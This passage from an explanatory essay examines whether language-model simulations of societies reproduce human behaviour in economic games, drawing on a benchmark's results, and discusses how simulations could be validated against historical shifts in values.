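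Descriptions of these experiments are probably in a language model's training data as well. A better test would use new songs or new political issues, and the researcher would publish the simulation's predictions before recruiting anyone. The same approach could show whether collective bias occurs only in language models. Forty groups of 24 people could choose from the same letters as the agents in the naming game. This would require 960 participants, fewer than half as many as the simpler party experiment.

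### Right at the start, wrong at the end

SILICA, the Bin Tareaf benchmark that includes the naming game discussed earlier, is the broadest comparison of simulated societies with human experiments so far. Its 12 models, most of them small, completed 9,115 runs. The benchmark also includes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about contributing to a common fund, a set of bargaining games and a number-choosing game that tests strategic reasoning. For each of these, Bin Tareaf took a target from published human results.

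For several targets, Bin Tareaf also set a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points for contributions to the common fund. A model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human figure lies entirely within the margin. This is stricter than requiring no significant difference, a test that a simulation can pass just because its results are noisy.

In the common-fund game, usually called a public-goods game, four players each receive 20 points in each of ten rounds. Every point a player contributes returns 0.4 points to each of the four, so the group receives 1.6 points in total, but the contributor loses 0.6 overall. People typically contribute about half their points at first and much less by the end. The table shows the average contributions of four of the models, alongside the human targets and agents that follow a simple rule.

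| Players | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Rule-based agents that cooperate if others do | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% |

Of the 11 models with enough runs, eight matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and one contributed less.

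The last round matters most in a study of value equilibria. A match in the first round shows only that agents start about where people do. Where they end depends on how they respond to one another, and small errors in those responses accumulate. Suppose both groups start by contributing half their points, then people reduce their contributions by 12.5% each round while agents raise theirs by 8%. After one round of changes, the groups are only about 10 percentage points apart. After nine, people contribute 15% of their points and agents contribute all of theirs. A researcher who validated the simulation on its first two rounds could easily have accepted it.

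Agents also responded differently from people to the option of punishing others. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used as a target, contributions rose when players could pay to take points away from others. When agents had the same option, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53 percentage points. The models that spent most on punishment tended to have the largest falls, and the two that never punished anyone didn't change. A simulation built on the models where contributions fell might have predicted that enforcing a norm weakens it.

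In the Prisoner's Dilemma, none of the 12 models had a cooperation rate within the 20% to 50% range reported for people. Six of them either always cooperated or never did, with no variation to two decimal places across 30 runs, so they failed to match the spread of human behavior as well as the average. Rerunning a society of such models, however many times, would not show the range of outcomes people might reach.

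Some of the agents' behaviour looks more like memory than a response to the situation. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always gave the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B cooperated in every round until the last and then defected 32% of the time. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, where defecting raises their payoff, and the model seems to have carried that pattern over to this version.

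A bargaining test gave similar results. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, but in a modified version it gave the responder 40 points. A responder who wants the most points should then refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason step by step, did this consistently. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was near the one researchers commonly report for people in the ordinary game, a third of the total. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points even though refusing would have given it 40.

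If agents keep using remembered thresholds when the payoffs change, they can't show where a society with different incentives would settle, which is one of the main things a researcher would want to learn from a rerun.

### Small changes and simple rules

Bin Tareaf also tested whether the results survived changes to the prompts. Changing what the agents knew or were asked to do, such as by giving them self-interested personas, significantly changed their behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in only 8 of 71. So the agents mostly ignored irrelevant details, which is somewhat reassuring.

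The exceptions were large, though. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate from 85% to about 27%, which is inside the human range. A researcher who listed the actions in the swapped order might have reported that the model cooperated about as often as people do.

Simple rule-based agents did better than the language models on some measures. Agents programmed to cooperate when others cooperate reproduced the human decline in contributions, which 10 of the 11 language models missed. Agents programmed to repeat whatever has paid off cooperated 42% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, inside the range that no language model reached, but they showed barely any decline in contributions. Researchers developed such rules partly to explain games like these, so their success is less surprising than it would be in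 a new situation. These rules also can't be used to simulate an argument about euthanasia. Still, if a language model can't beat a one-line rule on a game with known results, it is hard to justify trusting it on a moral question where the result is unknown.

Larger models might match people better, but the evidence is mixed. In the number-choosing game, the Qwen3 models behaved steadily more like people as they grew from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Over the same range, their final contributions to the common fund fell from 100% to zero, passing the human figure. Bin Tareaf tested no frontier models and makes no claims about them. They may respond to incentives much better, but that would not necessarily make them more like people.

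There are other reasons for caution. SILICA is a preprint by a single author, and some of its targets, including the one for punishment, come from a single human experiment. Most of the human participants were from Western countries, and many were university students. The targets are also mainly averages, so the benchmark doesn't capture how much human groups differ from one another.

### How much validation is enough

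SILICA grades claims in three tiers. A claim is exploratory if it holds in the basic set-up for at least one model. It is robust if it also survives most changes to the prompt in at least three model families and doesn't reverse when the payoffs change. It is transferable only if it also matches the human result within a preset margin and the transcripts show a similar mechanism. No claim was graded transferable. Convention formation was graded robust, with the minimum of three model families, and everything else was exploratory. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited a plan containing the margins about three hours before the first run, but the plan did not include the grading scheme.

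For some purposes, a simulation may only need to be good enough for exploratory research. *LLM social simulations are a promising research method* (Anthis, Liu et al., 2025) argues that the main problems with simulations are tractable and that researchers can already use them for pilot studies. A wrong result in a pilot can do little harm because a human study follows it. If one of ten messages looks persuasive in a simulation, the researcher tests that message on people and drops it if it fails.

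Anthis and colleagues are optimistic about simulations with language models, while Larooij and Törnberg (2025), whom Bin Tareaf cites on the other side, regard validation as the method's central unsolved problem. The two positions are compatible for pilot studies, because a later study with humans can catch the simulation's mistakes. A test of value equilibria has no such later study. If a developer aligned an AI system with the values that a simulated society settled on, the simulation would replace the final human study. Requiring validation first seems right for that use, even for someone who shares the optimism of Anthis and colleagues.

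### Predicting a change that has already happened

The most convincing test would be to predict a real change in values. In 1996, 27% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that same-sex marriages should be legally valid, and in 2021, 70% did. A researcher could build a society of agents with the views Americans held in 1996, run it for 25 simulated years and see whether it ends near 70%.

Success with an ordinary language model would be very weak evidence, because the model's training data includes the outcome. Hiding the date wouldn't help, since much of the training data about the people of 1996 was written later, by people who knew which side had won. The agents might find the winning arguments more persuasive than people did at the time, and the transcripts would still look natural.

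Researchers can make sure the model has not already seen the results by having it predict only what happened after its training data ended. That works for experiments, which produce results in days, but values change too slowly. If generational turnover raises support for some practice by 0.6 points a year, support will be only 1.2 points higher two years after the cutoff. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so researchers could not use it to tell a good prediction from a prediction of no change.

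Another option is to train a model only on text from before a given date. In 2025, Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of such models with cutoffs starting at 1913. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with yearly cutoffs from 1999 onward. Neither project tested simulated societies, but models like these could make such a test possible.

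An earlier cutoff leaves more value change to predict but makes the starting views harder to check. A model trained on text up to 1913 has more than a century of change to predict, but modern opinion polling only began in the 1930s, so nobody can check whether the simulated population starts with the right views. Surviving print also overrepresents people who wrote for publication. A model trained on text up to 1999 can start from good surveys, but has only about 25 years of change to predict. In both cases, the training text must exclude anything written after the cutoff, because a modern introduction to an old novel or a wrongly dated newspaper could reveal the outcome.

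The researcher must also decide what to tell the agents about later events. A society simulated from 1913 cannot foresee the First World War, which may have changed attitudes to women's suffrage. Leaving out the war makes the test unfair, but including it requires the researcher to use hindsight to choose which events mattered. One solution is to give the agents a fixed sample of each year's news, chosen by a rule that ignores the values under study.

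Even then, one correct prediction would be weak evidence, because history happened only once. Majority support for same-sex marriage is consistent with a simulation that produces it in 60% of reruns, but also with one that produces it in 95%. Researchers would need to test many past changes and check whether outcomes that appear in about 80% of reruns really happened about 80% of the time. Ten cases are not enough to show much, since someone guessing yes-or-no outcomes by coin toss would get at least eight right about 5% of the time.

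The cases should include movements that failed. If researchers choose only famous successes, such as women's suffrage and same-sex marriage, a simulation could score well by always predicting that people will become more liberal. The American temperance movement would be a good addition because it won a constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919 and lost it in 1933. A simulation starting in 1913 would have to predict both the ban and its repeal.
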